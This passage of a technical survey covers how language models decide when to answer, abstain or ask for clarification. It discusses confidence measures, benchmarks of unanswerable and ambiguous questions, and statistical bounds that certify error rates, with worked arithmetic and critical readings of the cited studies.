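This measure weights errors more evenly than AURC does, and it combines accuracy with ranking by design. Vashurin and colleagues use the prediction-rejection ratio, which divides a confidence score's improvement over random rejection by the improvement that a perfect ranking would achieve. Random rejection therefore scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1, whatever the model's accuracy. The ratio also works when the grader gives each output a quality score instead of a right-or-wrong verdict, which suits translations and summaries.

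In Ren and colleagues' experiment, each confidence score also chose the answers it was evaluated on, so accuracy could differ between scores even with the same model, and this affected the comparison. With GPT-3, the multiple-choice score ranked answers slightly worse than the yes-or-no score (AUROC of 0.480 against 0.485), but it had a larger area under the curve of accuracy against abstention (0.568 against 0.533) because it had chosen better answers.

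Calibration error, another common measure, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups. A score that assigns every answer a confidence equal to the system's overall accuracy has a calibration error of zero, as the malware study notes, but is useless for choosing which answers to withhold. Phillips and colleagues propose a measure closer to a developer's needs. They tune a threshold on held-out examples to a target error rate α, record the actual error rate R(α) on new questions, and average |R(α) − α| over targets from 5% to 30%. A system tuned to a 10% error rate that errs on 22% of new questions would contribute 0.12 to that average.

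All of these measures, apart from those that accept graded quality, treat every error as equally bad. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that AURC and excess AURC cannot distinguish systems whose errors differ in severity. Suppose two systems each give one wrong drug dose and one wrong film release date, and their errors fall at the same confidence ranks. The first system assigns higher confidence to the dose, and the second to the date. Their risk-coverage curves are identical, but a threshold between the two errors would let through the wrong dose from the first system and the wrong date from the second.

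### What short answers leave untested

Most of the evidence comes from questions answered with a name, a date or a few words, and most of the models have fewer than 15 billion parameters. Phillips and colleagues say it is unclear whether unanimous errors, or the benefit of combining entropy with a probe, extend to long texts or larger models. Cho and colleagues leave probes on freely written answers as an open problem.

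Semantic entropy may not distinguish accurate long answers from inaccurate ones. Suppose a model writes ten paragraphs about scurvy, and each mentions some detail that the others omit. No two paragraphs entail each other, so the procedure finds ten clusters. If the paragraphs are about equally probable, the entropy is about 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten. It would be the same for any other question that produced ten such differing paragraphs, whether they were accurate or full of errors. The entailment step may also be less reliable for long answers because the models that compare meanings were often trained on shorter texts, as Vashurin and colleagues note.

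P(True) and probes still produce a number for a paragraph, but it is unclear what that number should measure. If a paragraph gives the right cause of scurvy but the wrong dose of vitamin C, neither "True" nor "False" describes it well, and a probe trained on yes-or-no verdicts isn't trained to weigh the two statements. Ren and colleagues tested their scores on summaries of 1,000 Reddit posts, and self-assessment again performed better than string probability. But the grader was a model whose ratings matched human ratings only 71% of the time, and a summary can be checked against its source text, while an essay written from memory has no source text.

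Short-answer benchmarks also fix the mixture of questions. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions that all have answers, while TruthfulQA consists of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A risk-coverage curve describes how a confidence score performs on one such set, so a score that reaches 10% risk at half coverage on TriviaQA may do much worse for users who mostly ask questions like those in TruthfulQA. Many open-ended requests, such as a request for advice on a letter, also have no reference answer from which to calculate risk.

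## Controlled tests with unanswerable and ambiguous questions

Every question in TriviaQA has an answer, just as every photograph in ImageNet has a label. But users also ask questions that assume something false, questions whose answers nobody knows, and ambiguous questions, such as one about "the new game" that doesn't specify which game.

In theory, Chow's rule for acceptable sets still works here, because r is zero for every direct answer to a question that has no correct one. In practice, r is hard to estimate, because a score that drops when the model gets a trivia answer wrong may not drop when the question itself is flawed.

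### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Benedikt Wagner (2026) tested five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a collection that mixes answerable questions with ones that have no definite answer, many of them philosophical. Four models received 150 questions of each kind, and the fifth received 120 of each. Wagner compared the answers with lists of accepted names and sorted the questions into those answered correctly, those answered wrongly, and those that were unanswerable. The models got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right.

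He then trained simple classifiers on two kinds of input. The first was output confidence, measured by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of its first token. The second was the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The table gives the AUROC on held-out questions.

| Input | Task | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
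|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | right or wrong answer | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Output confidence | answerable or not | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden state | right or wrong answer | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hidden state | answerable or not | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Output confidence looks almost useless for recognising unanswerable questions because it falls about as much on answerable questions that the model gets wrong. On a standardised scale, Gemma's average confidence was 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong answers to answerable questions and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. Gemma got most of the answerable questions wrong. A developer who only wants to release correct answers can still get some use from such a score. However, it gives almost no indication of why an answer should be withheld, which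 matters if the model should do something other than stay silent when a question is faulty.

By contrast, the hidden-state classifier's average scores on Gemma were 0.90 for correctly answered questions, 0.86 for wrongly answered ones and −0.90 for unanswerable ones. This might have happened only because its training labels put right and wrong answers in the same class. Wagner therefore retrained it without any wrongly answered questions, and it still separated wrongly answered questions from unanswerable ones at 0.97 to 0.98.

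### How much of the signal is about answerability

Wagner's own controls considerably weaken the 0.97 to 0.99 result. A classifier that used only the words in each question, without a language model, reached 0.87. SelfAware took its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, so their vocabulary differs, and hidden states that encode a question's genre would score well on this test.

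Model output is also more informative than the table suggests if the prompt is direct. Wagner asked each model whether it could answer the question correctly and used the probability of "yes". This method reached 0.88 on Gemma and 0.81 on Llama, but only 0.59 to 0.66 on the three Qwen models.

To reduce the vocabulary problem, Wagner used CREPE, a set of questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Annotators found that about a quarter of the questions rest on a false premise. Wagner sampled 500 of these and 500 without a false premise, all from the same forum and period.

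| Signal | AUROC on SelfAware | AUROC on CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on output confidence | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Model's own estimate that it can answer | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Words of the question alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Classifier on the hidden state | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

Classifiers on the hidden state still did best on CREPE, but about three times in ten they rated a question with a false premise as sounder than a sound one. Asking the models whether the premise was false gave 0.64 to 0.67 on four models, but 0.43 on Qwen2.5 3B, which is worse than chance. The classifier trained on SelfAware reached 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE without retraining, so the two sets probably share some real component of answerability. Wagner credits earlier work with showing that hidden states encode it.

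Output confidence can sometimes identify unanswerable questions, and the dangerous ones are those that a model answers fluently. When Wagner asked Gemma ordinary factual questions about invented countries, output confidence separated them from questions about real countries with a score of 0.90, presumably because the unfamiliar names made the model less confident.

### Challenging the premise

Wagner tested the effect of instructing Llama 3.1 8B to point out false premises, using 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 sound ones. With an ordinary prompt, the model never explicitly challenged a false premise. With the instruction, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions, for instance by objecting that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. When Wagner gave the instruction only on the 35% of questions that the hidden-state classifier rated most suspect,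 the model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions.

Wagner describes this as roughly tripling the precision of the challenges, but on his figures the share of challenges aimed at a false premise rose from 56% to 75%, an increase of about a third. Half the questions in his sample had false premises, compared with about a quarter in CREPE. The table applies Llama's rates to 100 questions in CREPE's natural mixture.

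| Policy | False premises left unchallenged | Sound questions challenged | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never challenge | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Always give the instruction | 6.5 | 43 | 49 |
| Give it when the classifier is suspicious | 14.5 | 10.5 | 25 |

If both mistakes count equally, the classifier does no better than never challenging. If leaving a false premise in place counts twice as much, the totals become 50, 56 and 39.5, and the classifier is clearly worth using. A challenge must also correctly identify what is wrong. When Wagner compared the instructed answers with CREPE's reference corrections, an entailment model confirmed a correct challenge in only 47% of Llama's answers to false-premise questions, though it probably missed some valid paraphrases.

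### Two thresholds with separate budgets

Wagner's abstention policy releases an answer only if the answerability score and the answer confidence both clear their own thresholds. Each threshold enforces an error limit, so the system may answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and release at most 50% of its wrong answers. A binomial bound on separate questions checks both limits. Within those limits, the policy aims to release as many correct answers as possible. "Coverage" here means the share of the model's correct answers that the system releases, not the share of all questions it answers.

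On Llama 3.1 8B, the two-threshold policy passed both checks and released 12 of the 16 correct answers in the test set (75%). A single threshold on confidence released 5 (31%), and a classifier that merged the two signals into one score released 13 (81%). The gap between the two-threshold policy and the single threshold is probably real, but the merged classifier released only one more correct answer than the two-threshold policy.

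The two-threshold policy passed both checks on only two of the five models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Wagner writes that no other policy passed on the 14B model, but his detailed results show that a threshold on answerability alone also passed, with 35% coverage compared with 47% for the two-threshold policy. The smallest models gave so many wrong answers that the 50% budget was hard to meet.

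That budget is lenient. Llama's sample of 300 questions had about 63 correct answers, 87 wrong answers and 150 unanswerable questions. At 75% coverage, a system at both limits would release 47 correct answers, about 44 wrong ones and about 23 answers to unanswerable questions, so well over half of its released answers would be errors. In the check, Llama stayed well within its limits, releasing 3 of 18 wrong answers and none of 41 answers to unanswerable questions. At those rates, about a quarter of the released answers would be wrong.

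Do these results show that abstention needs two thresholds? Let a be the probability that a question is answerable, and k the probability that the answer is right if the question is answerable. Then r = a × k, and if both kinds of error cost the same, Chow's rule needs one threshold on r. Suppose abstaining has a loss of 0.2. A question with a = 0.99 and k = 0.84 has an r of 0.83, so the system should answer. One with 0.86 for both has an r of 0.74, so it should abstain. Separate thresholds of 0.85 would reverse both decisions. If answering an unanswerable question has its own loss d, the system should answer when

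a(1 − k) + (1 − a)d ≤ c,

which is still one threshold, on the expected loss. So the theory needs two sources of evidence but not two cut-offs. Wagner doesn't claim that his rule is optimal. Its advantage is that a developer can report a separate limit for each kind of error.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of unanswerable questions than SelfAware and CREPE. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 questions that call for abstention, involving unknown answers, false premises, facts that have changed since training, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. Some datasets came from existing benchmarks. The researchers made others by deleting the facts before the final question in mathematics or science problems, leaving questions like "How many apples are left?"

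One test of 20 models measured recall, the share of unanswerable or ambiguous questions on which a model abstained. Recall was near perfect on a set of questions about unknowable facts and near zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. Model size made little difference. Average recall was 0.66 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 0.64 with 70 billion and 0.68 with 405 billion.

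Training models to reason at length made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall of abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built on it | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1 32B, built on it | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The reasoning models often invented the missing facts. Their reasoning expressed doubt, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved, yet fail to abstain when it cannot. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on verifiable answers, which rewards definite solutions. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision.

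The benchmark's judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, counts a reply as an abstention if it says "I don't know", corrects a false premise, asks for clarification, adds a caveat about dates, or answers every reading of an ambiguous question. A model that always corrects false premises would therefore get the same recall as one that always says "I can't help with that". The judge matched human labels on 88% of a test sample. Its prompt includes the benchmark's label for whether the question calls for abstention, which could bias its verdicts in unclear cases towards that label.

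Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, ran newer commercial models on one dataset for each of the six varieties. The table gives recall.

| Dataset | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowable facts | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| Stereotype questions with missing details | 100% | 84% | 96% |
| Facts that have changed | 73% | 36% | 20% |
| Mathematics problems without a solution | 62% | 68% | 62% |
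| False premises | 56% | 59% | 67% |
| Controversial questions | 86% | 93% | 100% |

The models still answered about a third of the faulty mathematics problems and up to 44% of the questions with false premises, so newer models have not solved the problem. The figures on changed facts are harder to interpret. Kirichenko and colleagues labelled a question as one the model should decline to answer if the answer had changed between October and December 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. If those labels are still in use, a newer model that has learned the updated answer would lose marks for giving it.

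The results on controversial questions rest on a very small sample, since the percentages fit 14 controversial questions and four ordinary ones. Pan and colleagues blame "severe over-abstention" for Gemini 3's 50% accuracy on this dataset, but they also report that all its abstentions were warranted, so it must have answered ordinary questions wrongly.

### Questions with several readings

*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) uses the example "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" Sterling Holloway voiced it in the 1967 film, and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 remake. The person asking probably has one film in mind, unlike someone who requests any prime below 12.

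Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, separated doubt about the meaning of a question from doubt about the facts. The probability of an answer is

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | reading) × P(reading | question),

where the sum runs over the possible readings. Suppose the 1967 film has a probability of 0.6 and the remake 0.4, and the model names the right actor for either film with probability 0.9. "Sterling Holloway" then has a probability of 0.54, even though the model knows the cast of both films well. A clear question on which the model is simply unsure could have the same 0.54.

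In experiments with PaLM, the prompt for ambiguous questions had the model write out one clear reading before answering it. Confidence was the share of ten sampled answers that matched the model's most probable answer. On clear questions, this measure did about as well as string probability, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.84 on NQ-Open. On ambiguous questions, it was the most reliable score and the gains were larger.

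However, none of Cole and colleagues' scores reliably identified which questions were ambiguous. The best was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) reports similar results for three confidence scores, all with an AUROC below 0.60. Cole and colleagues suggest that almost every question is somewhat ambiguous, which would make the annotators' labels unreliable. Asking a model directly whether a question is ambiguous may work better, since *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions.

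### Answering, asking or correcting

A classifier with a reject option can only answer or abstain, but a language model can also ask what the user meant. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) credits Paek and Horvitz (2000) with choosing among these actions by expected utility. Suppose an error has a loss of 1, abstaining 0.2 and asking a clarifying question 0.05. For the two questions with a confidence of 0.54, answering has an expected loss of 0.46, which is higher than the loss from abstaining.

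| Question | Answer now | Abstain | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings, and the model knows both answers | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 |
| One reading, and the model is unsure of the facts | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 |

Asking is best for the ambiguous question because only the 0.1 chance of a factual error remains after the user replies. For the clear question, the reply adds no information, so the system incurs the penalty for asking and then abstains anyway. Chow's rule would abstain on both. Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score cannot identify the better action on its own.

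The model could also give one answer that suits several readings. Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, propose to choose the output y with the highest value of

Σ u(y, ω) × p(ω | x),

where ω is an unknown state, p(ω | x) its probability and u the usefulness of the output in that state. In the Jungle Book example, the states are the two films. "Sterling Holloway" is worth 1 for the original and 0 for the remake, so its average is 0.6. An answer that names both actors with their films might be worth 0.9 in either case, slightly less than 1 because it is longer, and its average is 0.9.

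Daheim and Gurevych tested the rule on other kinds of state, using tutoring strategies for replies to students and possible reviewer scores for reviews of papers. The system sampled 32 replies or 64 reviews, and a judge model rated how well each suited each state. For tutoring, the chosen replies raised the average reward from 0.858 to 0.892 and beat a plain sample 54% of the time. A cautious version, which maximised usefulness in the worst plausible state, lowered the reward to 0.809 because it favoured replies that suited generic strategies or gave away the solution.

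Averaging may explain only part of the gain, much of which may come from picking the best of 64 drafts. The model that predicted review scores was right about 30% of the time, and replacing its predictions with more accurate ones from human reviews made no significant difference to the reviews. The experiments gave the system no option to abstain or ask a question.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same average to readings of a question. A model lists the readings with weights, and another step estimates the reward of an answer under each. The weighted average is the value of answering now, which the system can compare with the value of asking. A language model estimates the rewards, so the estimates are open to the same grading errors as any judge's scores.

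The best response therefore depends on what is wrong with the question. If nobody knows the answer, the most useful reply is to say so, because asking the user to clarify won't help. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge prompt includes the example "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" The reply "leopards don't have wings" is better than a refusal, and a grader could reasonably accept it as correct, which would mean the question has a correct answer after all. They also give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. The model could ask for the weight, but it could also reply that the dose in milligrams is five times the weight in kilograms.

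Few benchmarks distinguish these replies. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) ran AbstentionBench with a prompt that offered "I don't know" and "False premise" as separate outputs, but the score still records only whether the model abstained. *When to Ask, When to Answer* scores asking as a separate action. It checks whether a system asks if and only if a reference is ambiguous, and whether it stops after as many questions as an ideal questioner would need. That number can be calculated because the environment is controlled, and the things a speaker might mean presumably form a known list.

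## Statistical guarantees for selective generation

Wagner checked his two error limits with a binomial bound, a formula that turns the number of errors in a graded sample into an upper limit on the error rate for new questions. Geifman and El-Yaniv used such a bound to certify their image classifier. The bound should carry over to text more easily than Chow's rule because it requires only ranked answers and a grade for each.

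### The certified threshold

A developer fixes the model and the confidence score, then collects a calibration set of questions drawn independently from the same source as future ones. The model answers every question, and a grader marks each answer right or wrong. Suppose a threshold accepts n of the answers and k of those are wrong. If R is the true error rate among accepted answers, then k behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability R.

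The upper bound on R is the largest error rate at which k or fewer errors would still occur with probability at least δ. With δ = 0.05, the bound holds with 95% confidence. The developer can certify the threshold if the bound is no higher than the target error rate.

The arithmetic is easiest when the accepted answers contain no errors. A true error rate of R produces n correct answers in a row with probability (1 − R)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

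R = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If all n accepted answers are correct, the bound is 5.03% for n = 58 and 4.95% for n = 59, so certifying a 5% error rate takes at least 59 accepted answers. Each error raises the number required.

| Errors among accepted answers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers needed to certify 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 | 181 | 208 |
| Observed error rate | 0% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.4% |

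Only accepted answers count, so a system that answers 30% of questions needs about 200 graded questions to collect 59 accepted answers. A 1% error target requires 299 accepted answers with no errors.

The formula covers one threshold chosen in advance. A developer who tries 100 thresholds and picks the most generous that passes may keep one that passed only by luck. One remedy is to divide δ by 100, which raises the minimum number of answers from 59 to 149. In *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026), which certifies single claims about images, allowing for up to 20,000 thresholds loosened the limit from 0.10 to 0.170.

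Another remedy is to test the strictest threshold first, loosen it step by step, and stop at the first failure. *COIN* (Wang, Duan et al., 2026) selects its threshold this way. Each test can use the full δ because a false certificate requires a pass at the first threshold whose true error rate is too high, which happens with probability at most δ. But the scan has to start at a threshold that accepts enough answers. Ten correct answers out of ten give an upper bound of 26% on the error rate, so a scan that started there would stop immediately.

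### Errors defined by entailment

The binomial argument still works for text once every answer has been judged correct or incorrect. Lee and colleagues use one-way entailment as the test. In their supervised algorithm, people label whether each generated answer entails its reference, and the algorithm applies the binomial bound to those labels. The labels do not always follow the definition. In one example, the question is when the Benjamin Button film came out, and the reference is December 25, 2008. The model answered that "The Curious Journey of Benjamin Button" was released in 2008, and Lee and colleagues present this as correct. But the year does not entail the date, and the film is called *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button*. A reasonable person might well accept the answer, but then the certificate limits the rate of answers that such a person would reject, not the rate that fail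 the entailment test.

Human labels are expensive, so their semi-supervised algorithm also uses questions whose answers nobody has graded. A model trained to recognise entailment scores each answer by one minus the probability that it contradicts the reference, and answers above a cutoff pass. This is a lenient test, since an answer that neither supports nor contradicts the reference can pass. Lee and colleagues correct for the mistakes with the identity

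true error rate = rate of failed answers + rate of wrong answers that passed − rate of right answers that failed.

Suppose the system accepts 1,000 answers and the entailment model fails 200 of them. If 50 of the failed answers are actually right and 30 of the passed answers are wrong, then 150 + 30 = 180 accepted answers are wrong, an error rate of 18%. The algorithm estimates the rate of failed answers from the ungraded questions and uses the human labels to limit the two kinds of mistake. It sets the cutoff so that wrong answers pass at no more than a chosen rate. Each estimate has its own bound, and the probabilities that the bounds do not hold add up to δ.

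Lee and colleagues tested this on questions from real web searches, aiming to keep errors at or below 25% with 98% confidence. They compared two confidence scores, string probability and self-consistency, which measures how well an answer agrees with other sampled answers. Their full method uses whichever score works better, or requires an answer to clear a threshold on each.

| Grading and confidence score | GPT-3.5 Turbo: answered | errors | Alpaca-7B: answered | errors |
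|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, self-consistency | 53% | 9% | 26% | 5% |
| Semi-supervised, string probability | 28% | 6% | 16% | 4% |
| Semi-supervised, self-consistency | 78% | 18% | 32% | 7% |
| Semi-supervised, either or both scores | 73% | 16% | 32% | 7% |
| Uncertified model labels, self-consistency | 79% | 18% | 32% | 7% |

The supervised algorithm with all the labels answered 75% of questions on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 30% on Alpaca-7B, so the semi-supervised algorithm did about as well with three quarters of the labels. The choice of score mattered far more. A poor score leaves the certificate valid but makes the system withhold more answers, and the method could not always meet the 25% limit when it used string probability alone.

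The error rates are well below that limit, especially for Alpaca-7B. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may be too loose. A loose bound makes the system decline questions it could have answered within the limit.

### Conformal abstention and answer sets

Another family of guarantees limits the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, instead of the error rate among the answers given. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) credits Yadkori and colleagues with this version and with the name "conformal abstention". The advantage of this version is that loosening the threshold never reduces the number of wrong answers released, whereas it can raise or lower selective risk, as it did for the ten ranked answers in the first section.

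This makes the calibration very simple. If a threshold would release k wrong answers on n calibration questions, the developer picks the loosest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 199 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the system can give up to nine wrong answers during calibration. The chance that it answers a new question wrongly is then at most 5%, averaged over calibration sets as well as questions. Because this limit counts all questions, including those the system declines, the error rate among its answers can be higher. If it answers 40% of questions, up to 12.5% of its answers, or one in eight, could be wrong.

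The answer sets of conformal prediction are harder to carry over to text. A classifier with ten labels can at worst return all ten, which is useless but short. For text, the set could include every string whose probability exceeds a cutoff. A correct sentence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about one in a million. A cutoff low enough to include that sentence could also include up to about a million other strings.

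Sampling keeps the sets smaller. Lee and colleagues describe a method by Quach and colleagues that draws answers one at a time and still guarantees that the set contains an acceptable answer at the chosen rate. The guarantee depends on the model producing the right answer often enough. If a model asked for the hottest planet answers "Venus" only 5% of the time, it needs 45 samples for a 90% chance of including that answer. If the model never produces a correct answer to 20% of the questions, sampling can't include a correct answer for 90% of them.

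A set that meets its guarantee still leaves the user to choose an answer. A set of "Mercury" and "Venus" contains the right answer, but the guarantee does not cover the user's pick. Wang and colleagues object that these sets usually contain wrong answers, so they apply their certified threshold to a single answer per question.

### Code, where tests replace entailment

Grading is easier in selective code generation. A developer can run each generated program on a set of inputs, compare its outputs with those of a trusted solution, and count the program as wrong if any output differs. The binomial bound then applies as before, and no one has to read the programs.

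A program that fails on 1% of inputs passes 100 randomly chosen tests 37% of the time and five tests 95% of the time. A certificate based on five tests per program therefore bounds only the rate of programs that fail at least one of those tests, and the true rate of faulty programs could be much higher.

A developer can instead use a weaker definition of correctness. By the same formula as before, a program that passes 59 random tests fails on at most 5% of inputs drawn the same way, with 95% confidence. That may not be what the user needs, since the failures could include an empty file or a leap year. The bound also applies to real use only if the test inputs resemble real ones.

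### When no threshold can meet the target

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, asks whether a target error rate is reachable at all. Let μ be the average loss if the system answers everything, and α the limit on the average loss among released answers. If the system abstains on a share a of the questions, the released answers contribute at most α(1 − a) to μ, and the withheld ones at most a, since no loss exceeds 1. So μ ≤ α(1 − a) + a, which gives

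a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

No confidence score can lower this floor. With zero-or-one losses, a perfect ranking reaches it exactly. In Kotte's tests, the average error rate was 44% on TriviaQA and 80% on NQ-Open. To keep errors to 10% of the answers it gives, the system would have to withhold at least 38% of its answers on TriviaQA and 78% on NQ-Open.

Partial credit raises the minimum share of answers a system must withhold, because withholding any one answer does little good when mistakes are spread thinly over many. If no answer can lose more than M, the same argument gives a minimum of (μ − α)/(M − α), where μ is the average loss and α is the limit. If the average loss is 0.20 and the limit is 0.10, the system must withhold at least 43% of its answers when the worst answer loses 0.33, compared with 11% when the worst answer could lose 1.

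The floor also depends on the grader. Kotte marked the trivia answers by exact match, so some of the 80% marked wrong were probably correct but worded differently. If a quarter of those were correct, the true error rate would be 60% and the floor would drop from 78% to 56%. The impossibility result is correct, but it applies to the error rate as measured by the grader.

Kotte then counted how often a certificate was available across 716 combinations of a model, a dataset, a confidence score and a target of 20% or less. The tasks were extracting names, filling in structured records, answering trivia and answering multiple-choice questions, and the models had 3 to 72 billion parameters. The study used three bounds, all of which allow partial credit:

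- Hoeffding's bound adds a fixed margin to the observed loss, depending only on the number of answers.
- The empirical Bernstein bound uses a smaller margin when losses vary little.
- The betting bound imagines a gambler who bets, answer by answer, that the loss will be below the limit. If the true loss is above the limit, the gambler's money is unlikely ever to reach 1/δ times the starting amount, so reaching it is evidence that the limit holds.

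The three bounds certified 51, 72 and 80 of the 716 combinations. The loss varied little in all but eight of the 80. The certificates were reliable, with no violations on the main test split and three in about a thousand across five splits. With a limit of 40%, the best bound certified 28% of the settings for extracting names, 19% for multiple choice and 13% for trivia.

The floor explains much of this low success rate, but the bounds also require many accepted answers. The table uses Kotte's formulas to give the number each bound needs to certify an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence when every accepted answer is correct.

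| Bound | Accepted answers needed |
|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 59 |
| Betting | at least 123 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 174 |
| Hoeffding | 738 |

The exact binomial bound applies only when each answer is judged right or wrong, as in trivia and multiple choice. Kotte notes that a tighter general bound exists but keeps the conservative bounds because they have had near-zero violations.

Kotte also calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 transfers. An adaptive method that adjusts the threshold using feedback also exceeded the limit at all seven step sizes tested. The average loss on every new dataset was at least 0.40, so a system that met the limit would have had to withhold at least a third of its answers. A monitor that received a verdict on every answer, including the withheld ones, never exceeded the limit and still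 released 65% to 97% of answers on easier data.

Kotte proves that if questions can change arbitrarily and verdicts are available only for released answers, no method can guarantee the limit at every moment and still answer anything. At the start, a system that has withheld every answer has no verdicts, so it cannot distinguish a stream of questions that the model always gets right from one that the model always gets wrong. If the system ever begins to answer, it may be doing so on the second stream.

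### Learning from users' ratings

Users normally give a thumbs up or down only to the answers they see. Lee, Jung and Park designed a method for this kind of feedback with a weaker guarantee, that the error rate over a long series of questions approaches the limit from above or below. The guarantee allows early errors, so it does not contradict Kotte's result.

For each question, the method picks one of 1,000 possible thresholds at random, in proportion to their weights, and then lowers the weights of thresholds that do badly. A correct answer has a loss of 0. If losses are rescaled so that a wrong answer has a loss of 1, abstaining has a loss of α + 1/λ, where α is the error limit and λ is the square root of the number of questions. This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost slightly above the error limit. For 30,000 questions and a 5% limit, the loss from abstaining is 0.056, so answering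 is worthwhile when the chance of an error is below 5.6%.

A single rating contains information about many thresholds. If the system answers with a confidence of 0.8, it would have given the same answer and earned the same rating at any threshold up to 0.8. If it abstains, it would also have abstained at any other threshold above its confidence. With 1,000 thresholds, using this information cuts the theoretical bound on lost performance by a factor of about 32.

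The guarantee is still loose. If the system answers all of 30,000 questions, their theorem guarantees with 95% confidence only that the error rate is at most about 7.5 percentage points above the limit. The measured results are better but depend on the mixture of questions. Lee, Jung and Park ran the method with a 10% limit on 60,000 questions drawn at random from TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions. The table gives the error rate among answers.

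| Share from Natural Questions | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |

Within each mixture, about 16% to 21% of answers to Natural Questions were wrong, compared with 5% to 7% for TriviaQA. The method controls the error rate over the whole mixture, so a user who asks only the harder questions gets about twice the target error rate.

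A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, rated the responses in these experiments. It saw the reference answer and agreed with human annotators on 92% of about 4,300 responses. Real users rarely have a reference answer. Someone who asks for the hottest planet may well give a thumbs up to the wrong answer "Mercury", and the method would then learn to release more answers like it.

### Mistakes in the calibration labels

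Mistaken labels can make a threshold too strict or too lenient, depending on which answers the grader gets wrong. Salem and colleagues tested random mistakes on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. They flipped a share of the calibration labels for Qwen3-4B and set a threshold for a 10% error limit.

| Verdicts flipped | Questions answered | True error rate among answers | Trials over the limit |
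|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
| 1% | 83.0% | 6.5% | 6% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 2.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 0.2% | 0% |

Flipping 10% of the verdicts cut coverage from 0.849 to 0.085, and the error rate stayed far below the limit. If the true error rate is r and the grader flips a share η of verdicts, the measured error rate is

r + η(1 − 2r),

which is higher than r whenever most answers are correct. With η = 0.10, even perfect answers would appear to have a 10% error rate. A threshold could then pass only when the calibration sample happened to contain few flips, which explains why coverage almost vanished.

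The row without flips is less reassuring, because the error rate exceeded the limit in 11% of trials and the method allows 5%. These figures match the single global threshold in Salem and colleagues' comparison, not the multi-threshold method they propose. They blame the violations on the small calibration set of about 586 questions and the looseness of the bound, but a loose bound should cause fewer violations. A likelier cause is that the method tests 100 thresholds, each at the full confidence level, and keeps the most permissive one that passes. The test sets were also small, so a threshold with a true error rate just under 10% would sometimes measure above 10%.

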